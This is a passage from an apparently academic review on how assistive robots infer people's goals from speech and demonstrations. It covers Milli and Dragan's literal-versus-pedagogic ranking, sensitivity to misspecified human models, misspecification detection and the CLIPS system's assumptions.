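The speaker tends to choose each new symbol by how much it would help a literal listener who has seen the earlier ones. This removes the independence assumption, but the probabilities in the worked example imply that the speaker never repeats a symbol. That is reasonable when a computer receives every click, but a robot in a noisy kitchen also needs to allow for mishearing the speaker. Putting the earlier conversation in the language model's prompt, as Ma and colleagues do, might help the robot do this, provided the prompt also describes what the robot did.

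### Literal and teaching speakers

People also differ in how much they adapt to a listener. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) studies this difference in demonstrations rather than speech. A literal person just does the task, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that teach the robot. The paper asks which kind of person it is safer for a robot to assume, and it calls the robot literal or pedagogic to match that assumption.

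In one of their examples, a robot watches someone to learn whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person is equally likely to take the grass or the pavement, but a pedagogic person always takes the grass. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that grass is allowed, and the person takes the pavement. A literal robot lowers that probability to 33%, while a pedagogic robot lowers it to zero. If the person was literal, the pedagogic robot's conclusion is far too strong.

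Milli and Dragan prove a ranking for any game in which person and robot share the same payoff. Write $V_{PL}$ for the payoff when a pedagogic person works with a literal robot, and likewise for the other pairs, with the person's type first. Then

$$V_{PP} \ge V_{PL} \ge V_{LL} \ge V_{LP}$$

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is the best response to a pedagogic person. The second holds because, by definition, a pedagogic person does at least as well with a literal robot as a literal person does. The third holds because the literal robot is the best response to a literal person. So a pedagogic person with a literal robot does at least as well as a literal person with a pedagogic robot.

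This makes the literal robot safer in the worst case, but not necessarily better on average. If the four payoffs are 10, 5, 4 and 3, the literal robot gets 5 when the person teaches and 4 when they don't, while the pedagogic robot gets 10 or 3. If half of all people teach, the pedagogic robot averages 6.5 and the literal one 4.5.

The experimental results favor the literal robot more strongly. Milli and Dragan used data from 60 people who moved through a grid in which each of three tile colors could be safe or lose them points. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would watch them and that they would also earn the learner's points. The robot had to infer which colors were safe. Even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, though the difference was not significant.

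One reason is that not everyone in the teaching group taught as the pedagogic model predicted. It fit only 70% of them better than the literal model. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell by ten points to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop was too small to make the pedagogic robot less accurate than the literal one, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways. Giving the robot a mixed model that predicted people's actions better did not improve its inferences.

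Milli and Dragan prove that a model can predict behavior better and still infer goals worse. In a version of their example with drinks, three people want tea and six want coffee. One of the tea drinkers and two of the coffee drinkers ask for "something hot", and the rest name their drink. An accurate model gives "something hot" a probability of one third for either drink, so with equal priors it puts coffee at 50%. A worse model, in which the probability is two thirds for coffee drinkers, puts coffee at 67%, which is correct. However, the worse model gets the right answer only because the equal priors are also wrong. With the true priors, the accurate model gives 67% and the other gives 80%. The example is a good reason to test an assistant on its inferences, but it doesn't show that accurate speaker models are undesirable.

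### Replies to Milli and Dragan

Sumers and colleagues accept that a pragmatic listener with the wrong model of the speaker will draw the wrong conclusions, so they have the listener infer something about the speaker along with what she wants. In the mushroom task, the listener estimates how far ahead the speaker is thinking, and they report that this reduces the risk. This seems more promising than assuming one kind of speaker in advance, but because Milli and Dragan's mixed model failed, the approach needs testing in each setting.

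*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (2022) reports a result that goes against the ranking. When the teacher wasn't trying to teach and gave 100 demonstrations per goal, a pragmatic learner scored 0.52 and a literal one scored 0.15. Both were artificial agents still learning the task, so the literal learner was probably far from the best response that the proof assumes.

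People can also adapt to the robot. Pu and colleagues had 48 people place symbols for a literal robot and a pragmatic one. Both robots showed their current guess after every symbol, and people communicated more efficiently with the pragmatic one. The teachers in Milli and Dragan's data had no robot to respond to, so they couldn't learn how one would interpret them.

Another option is to encourage people to be explicit. In the simulations in *Communicating with Speakers and Listeners of Different Pragmatic Levels* (2024), more literal language helped every learner, whether or not it could reason pragmatically. The simulations used a small artificial vocabulary, but Milli and Dragan similarly suggest that simpler robots may be better if people find them easier to teach.

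All this is a fair argument for CLIPS to leave out a detailed model of how the speaker thinks the robot will interpret her. In the earlier example, a request for the key alone made the yellow gem 75% likely under random selection and 94% likely if the speaker strongly adapts to the listener. If the robot assumes she adapts and she doesn't, it will be 94% sure of the yellow gem and stop allowing for the green one too soon.

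### How much a small error matters

No speaker model will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error in the model can change the inferred goal. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that when rewards are learned from actions, an arbitrarily small error in the model of the person can produce a very large error in the inferred reward. But their proof requires the person's behavior to differ from the model at exactly the actions in the data, which is unlikely in practice.

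The second result is more encouraging. If the models satisfy a smoothness condition, the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most $2/c$ times the average error in the model of the person, where $c$ measures how strongly the condition holds. The error in the model is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the model's. The condition means roughly that once raising a reward has made an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again.

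The bound applies to continuous reward parameters, so it doesn't cover a choice between four gems. The divergence is also an average, so it can be small even when the model makes rare but serious mistakes. Suppose one person in a hundred would say "Don't unlock the blue door", but the model gives this a probability of 0.0001. If the relative probabilities of all other utterances are correct, the divergence is only about 0.036, but the likelihood is too low by a factor of 100 when somebody says it.

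### Detecting that no goal fits

A robot could at least detect when its hypotheses don't explain a person's behavior. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses the rationality parameter $\beta$ for this. If the behavior looks nearly random under every hypothesis, the right hypothesis is probably missing.

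In one simulation, a robot arm learns how to carry a cup. Its hypotheses involve only efficiency and the distances to a table and a laptop, but the demonstration keeps the cup away from the person's body. The posterior spreads almost evenly over the hypotheses and favors the lowest values of $\beta$. The robot can then stop and ask, or ignore the input. In another example, someone pushes the arm to keep the cup upright, which isn't among the robot's hypotheses either. If $\beta$ is fixed, the robot wrongly changes how it treats the distance to the table. Estimating $\beta$ mostly prevents this change, but the robot still doesn't learn to keep the cup upright.

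*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (2024) uses a different warning sign. Its algorithm narrows down a continuous range of objectives, and the paper proves that if the true objective lies outside that range, the remaining set shrinks to the edge of the range. The program therefore reports a failure if its final estimate is very close to the edge. A list of four gems has no edge, so this test wouldn't work for CLIPS.

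Bobu and colleagues' test would be easy to add, because CLIPS already estimates $\beta$ for each possible goal. If the estimate fell for all four gems, the robot could ask what the woman wants. But the test covers only her actions. The closest equivalent for words is the Unspecified Goal in GOOD.

Neither test would catch most of the mistakes above. The woman who pauses to answer her phone looks perfectly rational if she wants the gem that requires help. The woman who asks for the blue key because she thinks the robot can't open doors says what someone who wanted the blue gem would say. A repeated request fits the yellow gem well every time. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong hypothesis can explain the input fairly well. A larger set of hypotheses makes this more likely. More varied input can eventually reveal the problem, but the robot may have opened the wrong door by then.

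### Can developers correct the assumptions?

People often defend explicit models on the grounds that developers can see and change the models' assumptions. The research proposal *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, by CLIPS lead author Tan, describes a planned web assistant of this kind as "reliable-by-design". Tan also proposes assistants that ask targeted questions and tell users things they may not know, which could help when users have mistaken beliefs.

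The history of CLIPS gives this defense some support. Ying and colleagues wrote in 2023 that real speakers leave actions out and divide work unevenly, and the 2024 system allowed for both. The treatment of repeated requests is just as easy to find because it is one line of the algorithm, which a developer could replace with a likelihood that depends on the conversation so far.

Other assumptions are easy to see but hard to change. Someone has to choose the salient actions for every new setting, and allowing for false beliefs multiplies the number of plans. A developer could find the error later, but that doesn't help the woman in the maze, because the robot still assigns a 98% probability to her wanting the blue gem. A current language model given the whole conversation might well recognize a repeated request or a "don't" without special programming, but if it got one wrong, its developers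 couldn't fix the error by correcting a single line of code.
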